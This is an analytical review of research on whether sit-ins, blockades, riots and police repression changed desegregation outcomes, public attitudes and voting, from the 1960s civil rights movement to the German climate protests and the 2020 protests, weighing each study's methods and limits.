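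The result held up in most of Biggs and Andrews's checks. It was larger when they used a different organisation's list of desegregated cities, and only slightly smaller when they compared cities within the same state. It was weakest when they left out the share of Black workers in skilled and semi-skilled manual jobs. The multiplier for desegregation by the end of 1960 then fell from 5.0 to 2.8, just short of statistical significance. They could not explain why that variable mattered, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

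They also could not adjust for factors that nobody recorded. If students were quicker to act in cities where they knew the mayor or the store managers would negotiate, some of the estimated effect of the sit-ins is due to that willingness.

### Boycotts and nearby victories

Pickets, boycotts and marches usually accompanied the sit-ins, and the study does not separate their effects from those of the sit-ins themselves. A sit-in campaign hurt a store when Black customers stayed away in support and when white customers stayed away to avoid trouble. A boycott could keep Black customers away without a sit-in, and a picket line outside could deter some white customers.

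Black purchasing power seems to have mattered. Raising the total income of a city's Black residents from $4 million to $22 million almost quintupled the odds of desegregation by the end of 1961, about the same effect as a sit-in. This fits Luders's cost model, in which a store gives in once holding out costs more than conceding. But cities with more Black income also had more Black residents, so the result may partly reflect the size of the Black population rather than its spending.

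Even if the boycotts accounted for much of the success, they might not have happened without the sit-ins. According to Biggs and Andrews, the sit-ins launched local campaigns that drew in far more people and led to months of negotiation. To the extent that the boycotts depended on the sit-ins, lawful protest alone would have achieved less than the boycotts did.

Lawful organisations helped turn the pressure from student sit-ins into agreements to desegregate. Cities with more members of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) were no more likely to have sit-ins, but they were more likely to desegregate. In most cities, established figures from the NAACP and the churches negotiated with white business leaders for the students, who took no direct part in the talks. This counts against Piven and Cloward's view that formal organisations mostly hold protest back.

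A city was also more likely to desegregate its lunch counters when there were sit-ins nearby. Orlando, Florida, and Fredericksburg, Virginia, did so with little protest of their own. Many store owners feared losing white customers to segregated competitors, and news that stores in a neighbouring city had desegregated without much harm would have reassured them. In the late summer of 1960, a city as close to desegregated cities as Covington, Kentucky, was about four times as likely to desegregate as an otherwise similar city as far from them as Tallahassee, Florida. This effect had faded by the summer of 1961.

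Some of the 49 cities that desegregated without an early sit-in may have done so because of sit-ins elsewhere. If so, comparing cities understates what the whole wave achieved. The sit-ins also had unusually good targets, since downtown stores were visible and relied partly on Black customers. Biggs and Andrews expect disruption to work less well when the target does not depend on the protesters' supporters or when a local campaign is isolated.

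### Did the protests change white attitudes?

A store can desegregate its lunch counter to stop losing money even if its white customers still favour segregation. *The Legitimacy of Protest* (Andrews and colleagues, 2016) used a 1961 survey of nearly 700 white Southerners to study whether living near civil rights activity made people more sympathetic to it. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Mazumder, 2018) looked for effects that lasted about half a century.

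Using surveys from between 2006 and 2011, Mazumder found that white people living in counties that had had a civil rights protest between 1960 and 1965 were more likely to support affirmative action and identify as Democrats, and less likely to express racial resentment. The difference in support for affirmative action was about 2 percentage points.

Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020) pointed out in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?* that Mazumder had not accounted for college education. Students led many of the protests, and graduates tend to hold more liberal views on race. A county with 100 college students in 1960 had a predicted 6% chance of a reported protest, while one with 25,000 had a 62% chance. When the researchers controlled for the number of students, the share of graduates and several other county characteristics, the difference in support for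 affirmative action fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

They then tried every combination of three measures of attitudes and three measures of protest. Only one of the nine results remained significant, a link between the number of protest events and lower racial resentment. The total number of protesters, which they consider a better measure, did not clearly predict resentment.

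The reanalysis leaves Mazumder's claim unproven but does not refute it. The 95% confidence interval for affirmative action runs from about −0.3 to 2.5 points, which includes both zero and the original estimate. The protest data were also poor, because Mazumder relied on reports in the *New York Times*, which missed every civil rights protest in 20 of the 64 counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960.

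Comparing counties may also miss such an effect. Civil rights organisers often hoped to sway people hundreds of miles away, as in Birmingham and Selma, where police violence drew national attention. If white people across the country changed their minds, those living near a protest might not have changed more than anyone else. Mazumder also counted any reported civil rights protest, lawful or not, so even a solid result would not have shown what the lawbreaking contributed.

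### Climate strikes and blockades in Germany

Research on German climate protests allows a closer comparison of tactics. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) used a large, year-round household survey to compare people who answered in the 14 days before a protest with people who answered in the 14 days after it. The survey's organisers plan the interviews long in advance, so whether a person answers just before or just after a protest is close to random.

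The researchers included 17 protest dates between 2016 and 2020 that made the main evening news. Some were global climate strikes by the youth movement Fridays for Future. The others were what the researchers call confrontational protests, in which members of the anti-coal group Ende Gelände and of Extinction Rebellion blocked coal mines, a power plant and roads.

In one study, the share of people with at least some concern about climate change rose by 0.98 percentage points after a climate strike and by 1.62 points after a confrontational protest. The 0.64-point difference is not statistically significant, so the study gives no clear evidence that either tactic raised concern more.

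Even a significant gap would have been hard to interpret. All five protests before 2019 were confrontational, and fewer Germans were worried about the climate in those years. Brehm and Gruhl found that protests had less effect when more people were already concerned. For every 10-point rise in prior concern, the effect shrank by about 1.4 points. If concern was 5 points lower before the average confrontational protest than before the average climate strike, that alone would produce a gap of

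5 × 0.14 = 0.7 points,

slightly more than the gap they observed.

The two groups also don't correspond exactly to legal and illegal protest. The researchers describe four of the 13 confrontational actions only as demonstrations or camps, with no blockade, and many of the climate strikers were pupils missing compulsory classes. The study could miss one advantage of lawbreaking because the researchers included only protests that reached the evening news. A blockade by a few hundred people may get that coverage when a lawful march of the same size would not.

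The results count against the idea that blockades generally make people care less about the climate. Concern did not clearly fall in any group studied, and among right-leaning people it rose by 3 points when both kinds of protest were counted together. Concern about crime also rose, by 1.1 points, perhaps because news of the protests made people think about lawbreaking. But crime was the only one of nine other worries to change significantly, so the rise could easily be chance.

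The survey did not measure what people thought of the protesters or whether they supported climate policies. The data also end in 2020, before activists began gluing themselves to roads in large numbers and before Just Stop Oil's motorway campaign in Britain.

### Persuading opponents or recruiting supporters

Illegal protest might affect opponents of a cause differently from people who already sympathise with it. Shuman and colleagues ran five studies on this, with 3,650 participants across four settings. They focused on members of advantaged groups who resisted change, since these are often the people who must make concessions.

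Three of the studies compared nonnormative nonviolent protest with normative protest, violence and no action. Nonnormative nonviolent protest was the only type that particularly increased support for concessions among resistant people. The researchers attribute this to "constructive disruption", in which opponents feel pressure to respond because the protest interferes with normal life, but also believe the protesters want to improve society. An orderly march may create too little pressure, while a riot may convince opponents that the protesters are hostile.

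The other two studies looked at real protests, one of them over two months. People who saw a protest as constructively disruptive were more supportive of the disadvantaged group. That fits the theory, but people who already sympathise with a group may be more likely to see its protests as constructive.

Shuman's doctoral thesis, *Generating constructive disruption* (2022), concludes that nonviolent nonnormative action works best for disadvantaged groups that want to win support for their policy goals. But "nonnormative" action can be lawful, so the benefit may not require breaking the law. Shuman (2020), a preprint of the five studies, notes that a movement that mainly needs more active supporters may do better with normative protest.

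A survey experiment on climate protest had less favourable results for lawbreaking. In *Does Climate Protest Work?*, Bugden (2020) surveyed 1,421 people in the United States. Peaceful marches increased support among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience increased it only among Democrats. Neither tactic changed support among Republicans, the group most likely to resist. The gains were also limited to people who were most certain that humans cause climate change. Bugden found no backlash in any group.

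These results conflict less than they seem to. Bugden studied support for the climate movement, while Shuman and colleagues studied support for concessions to a disadvantaged group. Someone may dislike a movement and still want the government to settle with it. Climate protesters also ask everyone to change how they use energy, rather than asking an advantaged group to share its rights or resources. Still, Bugden's results are a reason not to assume that civil disobedience will win over opponents of every cause.

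### What 120 academics thought

In 2023 the research group Social Change Lab and Apollo Academic Surveys asked 120 academics, mostly in sociology and political science, what makes social movements succeed. They rated "the strategic use of nonviolent disruptive tactics" the most important tactical factor (Apollo Academic Surveys, *Social Change and Protests*, 2023), and 69% called it quite or very important (Social Change Lab, *An expert survey on social movements and protest*).

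This ranking does not put disruption above lawful protest. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023) listed only six factors, such as avoiding violence, seeking media coverage and having ambitious goals, and large lawful demonstrations were not among them. Its questions on climate protest defined disruptive actions as nonviolent ones that might inconvenience people, so a lawful strike could count as disruptive.

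The academics' views also depended on the cause. For issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective, compared with 30% for issues with high awareness but little support, such as opposition to vaccination. 45% agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect, which suggests that many see disruption as both powerful and risky. Several objected to giving general answers. The sociologist Pamela Oliver commented that "context always matters" and answered with a left-wing American group in mind.

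For its survey, Social Change Lab chose about 100 academics whose work it thought was good or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied. The lab also asked people to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. The sample may therefore over-represent scholars who share the lab's interest in disruptive protest.

Expert opinion is still a useful check on the popular view. In a YouGov poll that Social Change Lab cites, 78% of the British public said disruptive protest hinders a cause, but scholars who have studied many movements may know of successes that the public has forgotten. These scholars presumably formed their opinions partly from studies like those above, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. It also can't replace a comparison that researchers have not yet made.

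### Separating lawbreaking from disruption

A better test would compare protests that are equally disruptive but differ in whether they are legal. Researchers could, for example, compare teachers' strikes of similar length in American states where such strikes are legal and in states where they are not. The school closures would put similar pressure on officials, though researchers would still have to account for other differences between the states. None of the studies above makes such a comparison, so every row of the table mixes the effect of breaking the law with something else.

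| Evidence | Estimated difference | Why it does not isolate illegality |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch-counter sit-ins | Odds of desegregation about 5 times as high as in cities without early sit-ins | Sit-ins disrupted trade and usually came with boycotts and pickets |
| Civil rights protest and later white attitudes | 1.1 points more support for affirmative action, not significant | Lawful and illegal protests counted together |
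| German climate protests | Concern rose 0.64 points more after confrontational protests than after climate strikes, not significant | Blockades were both illegal and disruptive, and some "confrontational" protests were demonstrations or camps |
| Studies of constructive disruption | More support for concessions among resistant people than after normative protest | "Nonnormative" covers lawful strikes as well as illegal sit-ins |
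| American climate experiment | Marches moved Democrats and independents; civil disobedience moved only Democrats | Civil disobedience differs from a march in disruption as well as legality |

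## How riots changed voting: the 1960s, Los Angeles in 1992 and later cases

The best-known studies of how riots affect voters reach opposite conclusions. Wasow concludes that riots by Black Americans in the 1960s turned white voters away from the Democratic Party and probably got Richard Nixon elected president. Enos, Kaufman and Sands report in the *Online Appendix* to their 2019 article on the Los Angeles riot of 1992 that voters near the riot became more willing to pay for public schools.

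### How protest reaches voters who never see it

Few voters see a protest in person, so most of its effect on an election has to come through the news. Activists stage events that reporters will want to cover, and their conduct affects what the stories are about. Wasow calls this "agenda seeding". Southern civil rights groups often protested in the morning so that film could reach New York by plane before the evening news.

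The model has four cases, depending on whether each side uses violence.

| | Authorities hold back | Police or vigilantes attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Protesters nonviolent** | Less coverage, mostly about rights (a picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi) | Heavy coverage, still about rights (Birmingham and Selma, Alabama) |
| **Protesters violent** | Coverage about disorder (Albany, Georgia, in July 1962) | Heavy coverage, mostly about disorder (Watts, Los Angeles, in 1965) |

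Police violence mainly increases how much coverage a protest gets, while the protesters' conduct determines what the coverage is about. In Albany, police chief Laurie Pritchett had deliberately restrained his officers. When some protesters threw bricks and bottles at the police, the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and Martin Luther King called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

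To test the model, Wasow drew a random sample of 500 Black-led protests and collected 3,213 newspaper articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Some of this difference reflects the events themselves rather than framing, since a reporter describing a riot in which police shot people would almost have to use the word "shot".

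Wasow also checked whether the protests or the attention came first. Nonviolent protests predicted the next day's headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, and riots predicted headlines and speeches about riots. But riots did not significantly predict how many people named crime and disorder as the country's most important problem, and the argument about voting depends most on that link. The polls came at irregular intervals, and monthly data may be too coarse to show whether riots or public concern rose first. Concern was high in August 1967, after a summer of riots, when about 41% of Americans named crime and disorder as the most important problem.

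### Counties near a protest, 1964 to 1972

For the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, Wasow counted a county as exposed if a Black-led protest had taken place in the previous two years within 100 miles, a distance meant to approximate the reach of local news. He compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for changes in income, unemployment, population and other characteristics. Much of the analysis used only counties that were at least 90% white, where the vote is a good guide to how white people voted.

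In those counties, the Democratic share of the vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher after nearby nonviolent protest. It was 2.2 to 5.4 points lower after nearby violent protest, depending on the data and the statistical model.

Comparing a county with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between counties, such as a long Republican tradition, but not of changes that happened at the same time as the protests. Rising crime around a city, for example, could have both contributed to a riot and pushed nearby suburbs towards the Republicans. Wasow used rainfall to deal with this problem for riots, but not for nonviolent protest, because the data include only 18 Black-led nonviolent protests in the four weeks after King's assassination. The finding that nonviolent protest helped the Democrats therefore depends entirely on statistical adjustment.

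Wasow notes that both nonviolent and violent protests often involved illegal acts, but the analysis sorts protests only by violence. A march with a permit and a sit-in that ended in arrests both count as nonviolent, so the 1.6 points could have come from either legal or illegal protests.

### Rain in April 1968

King's assassination on 4 April 1968 set off 137 violent protests, about 95% of them within a week. Wasow used rainfall in that week as an instrumental variable for the riots. In counties that were at least 90% white, a nearby riot lowered the Democratic vote share that November by 5.6 percentage points in one version of the analysis and 7.9 in another.

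Two placebo tests support this result. Rain in the first days of April, before the assassination, did not predict the November vote. Neither did rain between 11 and 30 April, when few riots took place.

| What Wasow compared | Estimated change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|
| Counties near nonviolent protest, 1964–72 | +1.6 points |
| Counties near violent protest, 1964–72 | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
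| Counties near a riot in April 1968, without using rain | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Counties near a riot in April 1968, using rain | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

The estimates that use rainfall are three to five times as large as estimates for the same riots that don't. Both could be right if voters were unusually easy to sway in the places where rain determined whether a riot took place. But rain may also have been related to the vote in ways that had nothing to do with riots, a problem Mellon warns of in all studies that use weather this way. Researchers who replicated 67 political science articles found that estimates using instrumental variables, such as rainfall, were usually larger than ordinary ones. In studies without random assignment, the gap was widest where the instrument was weakest, which suggests that many such instruments affect the outcome by more than one route. Wasow's instrument,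 however, comfortably passes the usual test of strength.

Wasow's study faces the same objection as the Tea Party study in *When do protests affect policy?*, that neighbouring counties share their weather. The Tea Party researchers checked rain on 627 other dates, while Wasow had two placebo periods from a single month. Wasow's data and code are public, but other researchers do not appear to have published a reanalysis.

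All the methods suggest that the Democrats lost white votes because of riots. The evidence is considerably better for a loss of about 2 points than for a loss of 6 or 8.

### Did the riots elect Nixon?

Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times, assuming that King had lived and the 137 riots had not happened. Each simulation moved votes from Nixon to the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, in the counties near a riot. The shift averaged 1.96 points, a cautious figure from the estimates that did not use rain. Humphrey won 7,519 of the 10,000 elections. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio, for a total of 275 electoral votes, with 270 needed to win.

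The simulation varied the size of the shift very little, so nearly every run assumed a loss of between 1.5 and 2.5 points. The calculation does not apply if the true loss was 1 point or if the design is biased, so the result does not mean there is a 75% chance that the riots decided the election.

It also assumes that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon. In a county with 100,000 voters, a shift of 1.96 points is 1,960 people. If they all switched from Humphrey to Nixon, the gap between them changed by 3,920 votes. If they stayed home or voted for George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate, it changed by only 1,960. Humphrey's majority in the most common result was so narrow that he needed all four of the larger states.

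The simulation does show that the election was close enough for an effect of about 2 points to matter. It changes votes only in counties within 100 miles of a riot, so if people further away also turned against the Democrats after watching the riots on television, the party lost more votes than the simulation estimates.

### School bonds in Los Angeles

On 29 April 1992, a jury acquitted four white Los Angeles police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. The riot that followed lasted until 3 May and left 54 people dead and more than 2,300 injured. Police made over 11,000 arrests. About a month later, Californians voted in a primary election whose date officials had set long before the riot, so the timing was coincidental.

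The ballot had separate measures on state borrowing for school buildings and for universities, and voters had decided a similar pair in June 1990. Enos and colleagues reasoned that voters would connect public schools, but not universities, with the needs of poor Black neighbourhoods. They could therefore use the university vote to measure general willingness to pay for education, and any change in the school vote beyond the change in the university vote might be due to the riot.

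The calculation, a double difference, looks like this for a hypothetical precinct with 1,000 ballots in each election.

| Yes votes | 1990 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bonds | 500 | 580 | +80 |
| University bonds | 510 | 540 | +30 |
| Schools minus universities | −10 | +40 | +50 |

Support for schools rose by 8 percentage points and support for universities by 3, so the estimated effect is the difference, 5 points.

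The real figures cover the Los Angeles basin, the part of the county within about 30 kilometres of the intersection of Florence and Normandie Avenues, where the riot began. There the school bonds received 5,217 fewer Yes votes than the university bonds in 1990 but 19,098 more in 1992, a swing of

19,098 + 5,217 = 24,315 votes.

The average rise across 1,676 precincts was 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 6.1). The researchers estimated a rise of 7.3 points among African Americans and 2.8 among white voters.

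The same calculation gives −0.4 points for California as a whole and slightly negative results for San Diego, San Francisco and Alameda counties. People there had also seen the beating and followed the trial, which suggests that the rise in the basin came from having the riot nearby. But the figure for Los Angeles County as a whole is only +0.3. If that figure is comparable with the basin's, support for schools relative to universities must have fallen in the rest of the county, which includes the San Fernando Valley and the desert towns.

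### A similar pattern before the riot

Enos and colleagues lacked the data to check properly whether support for the two kinds of bond had moved in parallel before the riot, so they relied mainly on distance. The rise in support was greater closer to the riot, and distance from the riot predicted it better than distance from other Black neighbourhoods did.

Enos and colleagues also looked at November 1986 and November 1990, two elections before the beating in which Californians voted on both school and university bonds. Their regression lines imply roughly the following rises in support for schools relative to universities.

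| Distance from Florence and Normandie | 1986 to 1990, no riot | 1990 to 1992, riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 6 points | 8.4 points |
| 10 km | 4 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 km | 2 points | 1.4 points |

The researchers stress that the link with distance was weaker before the riot. They also warn that the earlier elections are an imperfect comparison, because they were four years apart and were general elections, which draw different voters from primaries. Still, the school vote had already risen about 6 points near the future site of the riot. At the same yearly rate, it would have gained about 3 of the 8.4 points by 1992 anyway. The riot may well have added to the rise, but 4.9 points is probably too high an estimate of its average effect.

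The separate figures for Black and white voters are less certain than the total. Ballots are secret, so the researchers had to infer how each group voted from the results and racial make-up of whole precincts, a method called ecological inference. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) shows how badly a simple version can fail. In North Carolina in 1968, Wallace, a segregationist, tended to do better in counties with more Black residents, probably because white people there supported him most strongly. Simple ecological inference would suggest that Black voters favoured him, but a survey in the former Confederate states found that only 0.3% of them had chosen him.

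Enos and colleagues used a more careful method but still assumed that people of the same race vote similarly whatever the make-up of their precinct. They consider this assumption fairly safe for Black voters in Los Angeles, over 95% of whom registered as Democrats, but less safe for white voters. Wasow largely avoided the problem by using counties that were almost entirely white.

### New voters or changed minds

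The riot could have helped the school bonds by changing people's minds or by bringing new people to the polls. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people registered to vote in the basin, compared with 5,579 in the week before. Some of them would probably have registered earlier if the riot hadn't disrupted the last days before the deadline, which officials extended by four days. But the surge was also larger than those before the other primaries in the researchers' data.

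The makeup of new registrants also changed, with the Black share rising from about 14% to 26%. Among white people who registered with one of the two main parties, the share choosing the Democrats rose from about 65% to 75%. People who registered just after the riot voted as regularly in 2004 as those who registered just before it, and most of the Democrats among them were still Democrats in 2005. A lasting effect on who takes part in elections may matter more than a single vote on school buildings.

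Enos and colleagues estimate that new voters account for just over half of the 24,315-vote swing. They assume that 80% of the new registrants turned out and that 62% of those voted for the school bonds:

24,587 × 0.80 × 0.62 ≈ 12,200 votes.

They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out people who were already registered but voted only because of the riot. But new registrants may account for much less than half of the swing, because the swing is the change in the gap between school and university votes, and a new voter who said yes to both adds nothing to that gap.

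On balance, the gain in Yes votes came from people who answered the school question instead of leaving it blank, not from opponents who changed their minds. In 1990, 10,710 fewer people voted on the school bonds than on the university bonds, while in 1992, 17,301 more did. This swing of 28,011 votes is larger than the swing in Yes votes alone. Ballot order is unlikely to explain it. Tired voters skip later questions, and the school question moved from after the university question in 1990 to before it in 1992, but the order changed in the same way throughout California, where the double difference was close to zero.

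A survey under way during the riot provides more direct evidence on persuasion. Among 426 Black respondents, support for education spending was no higher after the verdict than before, but it had little room to rise because nearly all of them already said the country was spending too little. The white sample was small, and the people interviewed after the riot differed from those interviewed before it, so we can't tell from the survey whether white voters changed their minds.

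### Why both findings can be right

Wasow and Enos and colleagues studied different voters making different choices. Wasow's main estimates cover presidential voting by white people who lived within 100 miles of a riot. Enos and colleagues studied support for funding local schools among all voters in a diverse city, including those who lived among the rioters. Someone could vote for better schools in the hope of preventing another riot and still prefer a presidential candidate who promised law and order.

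A hypothetical state shows how a riot could produce both results. The city where it happens has 100,000 voters and the suburbs have 400,000.

| | Voters | Shift towards the rioters' demands | Votes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100,000 | +5 points | +5,000 |
| Suburbs | 400,000 | −2 points | −8,000 |
| State | 500,000 | −0.6 points | −3,000 |

A measure that only the city votes on becomes more likely to pass, while a candidate for governor who sympathises with the rioters loses support. The rioters may therefore have helped their cause if they wanted something the city council could grant, but they probably hurt it if they needed a law from the state or from Congress.

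The number of riots may also matter. More than 750 Black-led protests turned violent in the period Wasow studied, and he accepts that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. Voters may respond to a single riot by asking what is wrong, but want more police by the fourth summer of riots.

Enos and colleagues argue that earlier research could have mistaken existing trends for backlash. If riots tend to break out where white opinion is already hardening against Black residents, voters there will look more conservative afterwards even if the riot changed nothing. Wasow's comparison of counties over time is open to the same criticism, so his argument relies heavily on the rainfall analysis despite its weaknesses.

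### London in 2011 and Barcelona in 2016

Riots spread across London in August 2011 after police shot dead Mark Duggan, a Black man. The following May, the Conservative mayor, Boris Johnson, stood for re-election. A backlash against the riots should have helped Johnson, because voters associated his party with law and order.

Researchers compared electoral wards 0.5 to 3 kilometres from a riot with wards 3 to 5.5 kilometres away. The Conservative vote share fell by 1.5 points more in the closer wards. It fell by 2.2 points more in wards where at least one resident faced charges for rioting than in other wards nearby. Turnout also rose in both comparisons. Estimates by race, which again rely on ecological inference, suggest that both white and Black voters moved away from the Conservatives, and that turnout rose among white voters but did not clearly change among Black voters.

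The London result supports the idea that people near a riot can become more sympathetic to the rioters' side, and extends the finding from a ballot measure to an election for office. But London's rioters tended to come from poorer areas, and the Conservative-led national government had begun cutting public spending in 2010, so those areas might have turned against the Conservatives without any riot. The researchers found no sign of different trends before the riots, but the last earlier election they examined was in 2008, before the cuts. Johnson still won, with about 51% of the vote.

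In Spain, a riot reduced support for the 15-M movement, a largely peaceful movement that had filled the country's squares in 2011 to protest against austerity and corruption. In May 2016, people in Barcelona fought the police over the eviction of a squat while interviewers were carrying out a survey there. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) compared people interviewed before and after the clashes and found that support for 15-M was about 12 points lower afterwards. Support fell less among core supporters.

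The timing of the interviews makes this a good natural experiment, but it measures opinion of the movement only over a short period. It does not show whether people changed their views on evictions or austerity, or later voted differently. The Los Angeles and London studies measured votes, not opinions of the rioters, so voters there could have disliked the rioters just as much.

### The protests of 2020

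In 2020 Donald Trump campaigned against the unrest that followed George Floyd's murder. The host of *Racial Protest Violence and Backlash*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Wasow as a guest, described this as an attempt to repeat Nixon's 1968 campaign. This time the Democrats suffered no clear overall loss, and Gethin and Pons found a gain for them.

Most of the protests in the summer of 2020 were peaceful, unlike those of April 1968. *Populism and Protest* puts the share at 93%. If most voters thought of the movement as peaceful, the violent events may have done less damage than the riots of the 1960s. The overall effect on the vote cannot show whether the violent events helped, hurt or made no difference.

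Shuman and colleagues found in *Protest movements involving limited violence can sometimes be effective* (2022) that a mixture of nonviolent and violent protest was associated with greater support for the movement's policy goals among conservatives living in relatively liberal areas. They found little sign that it reduced prejudice. As in Los Angeles, people near the unrest became more willing to accept a policy without necessarily thinking better of the people demanding it. But the finding is limited to that group in those areas, and violence was not randomly assigned to cities. It may have been more likely where protests were larger or police reform was already under discussion.

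Some activists believe that riots help. For *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, Ebbinghaus (2026) interviewed 37 Black Lives Matter activists in Minneapolis and St. Paul who had not taken part in the riots. They argued that riots impose economic costs, weaken the state's claim to authority and make later nonviolent protests more credible. They also acknowledged that riots can damage the movement's reputation and harm Black communities. Their accounts help explain why a movement might defend rioting but are not evidence of how other people voted.

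### The cost to Black homeowners

Riots also affect the places where they happen in many ways that votes don't measure. *The Economic Aftermath of the 1960s Riots in American Cities* (William Collins and Robert Margo, 2007) used census data from 1950 to 1980 to compare property values in cities with more and less severe riots. It also used rainfall in April 1968 as an instrument, so some of the doubts about Wasow's rainfall estimates apply here too.

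They found that the riots lowered the value of Black-owned homes between 1960 and 1970, and that values recovered little or not at all in the 1970s. A house is many families' main wealth, so a loss that lasts ten years can reduce what they leave to their children. Even where a riot increased votes for better schools, Black homeowners may have been left with less wealth for years afterwards.

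## When repression wins sympathy for protesters

In Wasow's account of the 1960s, nonviolent protesters gained most from news coverage when police attacked them. This is an example of repression backfire, in which authorities lose support by using force against protesters. Protesters often draw that force by breaking a rule. If sympathy depends on a crackdown, and a crackdown depends on an offence, people who stay within the law may miss out on that sympathy.

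Smithey and Kurtz (2018) give the example of the University of California, Davis. In 2011 students there sat across a campus path and refused to move, and a police officer walked along the line spraying them with pepper spray. The sequence has five steps:

1. Protesters break a rule or defy an order.
2. Police respond with force.
3. People who were not there see it, usually on film.
4. They judge the force out of proportion to the offence.
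5. Some of them start to support the protesters or join them.

Any step can fail. If each of the last four followed from the one before it 70% of the time, only

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

of rule-breaking protests would end in a gain of support. Smithey and Kurtz argue that protesters improve the odds at the fourth step by staying nonviolent, which sharpens the contrast with the police.

### From moral jiu-jitsu to managing outrage

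The idea goes back to Richard Gregg, an American who travelled to India to study Gandhi's campaigns and published *The Power of Nonviolence* in 1934. Under British rule, only the government could make salt or license others to make it. In 1930 Gandhi led a legal march of about 200 miles to the sea, then broke the law by making salt there. Weeks later, volunteers walked up to the guarded salt works at Dharasana. Police beat them to the ground with steel-covered batons, and more volunteers took their place.

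Gregg called the effect "moral jiu-jitsu". He expected attackers who met no resistance to lose their moral balance and feel disgust at what they were doing. But when Thomas Weber, a scholar of Gandhi, re-examined Dharasana in 1993, he found that the police had felt no such disgust, and that some had hit harder because their victims would not fight back. The beatings damaged British rule anyway, because an American reporter, Webb Miller, described them to readers around the world.

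Gene Sharp's version, "political jiu-jitsu" (1973), fits this better because it does not require the attackers to change their minds. Support shifts among bystanders, the government's own allies and the protesters' own community. In January 1905 the tsar's forces shot peaceful marchers in St Petersburg, and two days later the Russian finance minister reported that the killings had damaged the country's credit abroad.

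Many massacres produced no such reaction, and Sharp did not discuss them. Indonesian troops had committed massacres in East Timor long before the one at Dili in 1991, with little response from other countries. The social scientist Brian Martin argues that authorities limit the reaction by hiding the attack, discrediting the victims, putting out a misleading account, referring complaints to slow official inquiries, and threatening or rewarding witnesses. After Dili, Indonesia cut communications and gave a death toll of 19, then 50, while an independent inquiry counted 271. The cover-up failed because the filmmaker Max Stahl had hidden his tapes in the cemetery, and a friend later carried them out of the country. Martin's *When repression backfires* describes the massacre as devastating for the East Timorese in the short term but a powerful blow against the occupation in the long term.

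Martin's account explains why film matters so much, but it is hard to refute because when no outrage follows an attack, one can always say that the authorities managed it well.

### Albany, Birmingham and Selma

Historians often compare three civil rights campaigns to show how much depends on the police. In Albany, Georgia, protesters began marching against segregation in late 1961. The police chief, Laurie Pritchett, kept his officers restrained and had hundreds of protesters arrested. The movement hoped to fill his jail but couldn't, because he sent the overflow to jails in rural counties, according to *Dennis Roberts Journal*, a participant's diary apparently from 1963.

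The diary also suggests that the restraint did not extend to the jail cells, where reporters could not film as they could during arrests. Activists shared cells with local white thugs, one of whom had beaten the activist William Hansen nearly to death the year before.

*Settling Down for the Long Haul* (Wall, 2018) follows the civil rights movement in southwest Georgia from 1945 to 1995 and finds that it persisted long after Martin Luther King's brief involvement. King left Albany in 1962 without a settlement, and many accounts call the campaign there a failure. At most, the campaign shows that orderly arrests denied the movement a quick victory.

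In the spring of 1963, Bull Connor, the police commissioner of Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them schoolchildren. In polls Wasow collected, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Birmingham doesn't explain the whole rise. That June, President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill on television, and a gunman murdered the activist Medgar Evers in Mississippi.

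Sympathy was only one of the things that moved people in Birmingham. The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday* recounts that Black protesters filled the downtown streets and the aisles of stores, and that the merchants agreed to desegregate within three days. The merchants were probably thinking about their sales. Sympathy better explains what happened in Washington, where the decision-makers had no businesses in Birmingham to protect.

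Organisers chose Selma, Alabama, for their 1965 campaign with television coverage in mind. Wasow notes that it lay near the network affiliates in Montgomery. According to The New Republic, the historian David Garrow argues that King set out to provoke police assaults there to build support for a voting rights law. The local sheriff, Jim Clark, was likely to respond with violence, and *Caretakers of the Color Line*, a study of Southern sheriffs, concludes that the conduct of men like Clark directly affected how events such as the Selma march unfolded. On 7 March, state troopers and Clark's men beat marchers at the Edmund Pettus Bridge. Eight days later, President Johnson asked Congress to pass a voting rights law.

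Selma can't show what an average march would achieve, because organisers picked it partly for its sheriff. The three campaigns also differed in ways unrelated to the police. In Albany the movement attacked segregation in general, while in Birmingham it concentrated on downtown stores, which could lose business.

### Arrests, trials and bail

In 1984, the sociologist Steven Barkan compared several Southern campaigns and found that the movement lost where white officials used the law and avoided violence, as they did in Albany. Prosecution frightened people and used up the movement's time and money. Local courts were so hostile that defence lawyers had little hope of an acquittal and used the trial mainly to build a record for a federal appeal, which could take years.

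The cost of bail alone could stop a campaign. If police arrest 500 marchers and a judge sets bail at $200 each, organisers must raise $100,000 or leave their people in jail. In October 1960 some student activists proposed "jail, no bail", partly because the movement had little money and partly because serving a sentence dramatised the injustice. Pritchett's arrangement with the rural jails made that tactic less effective too.

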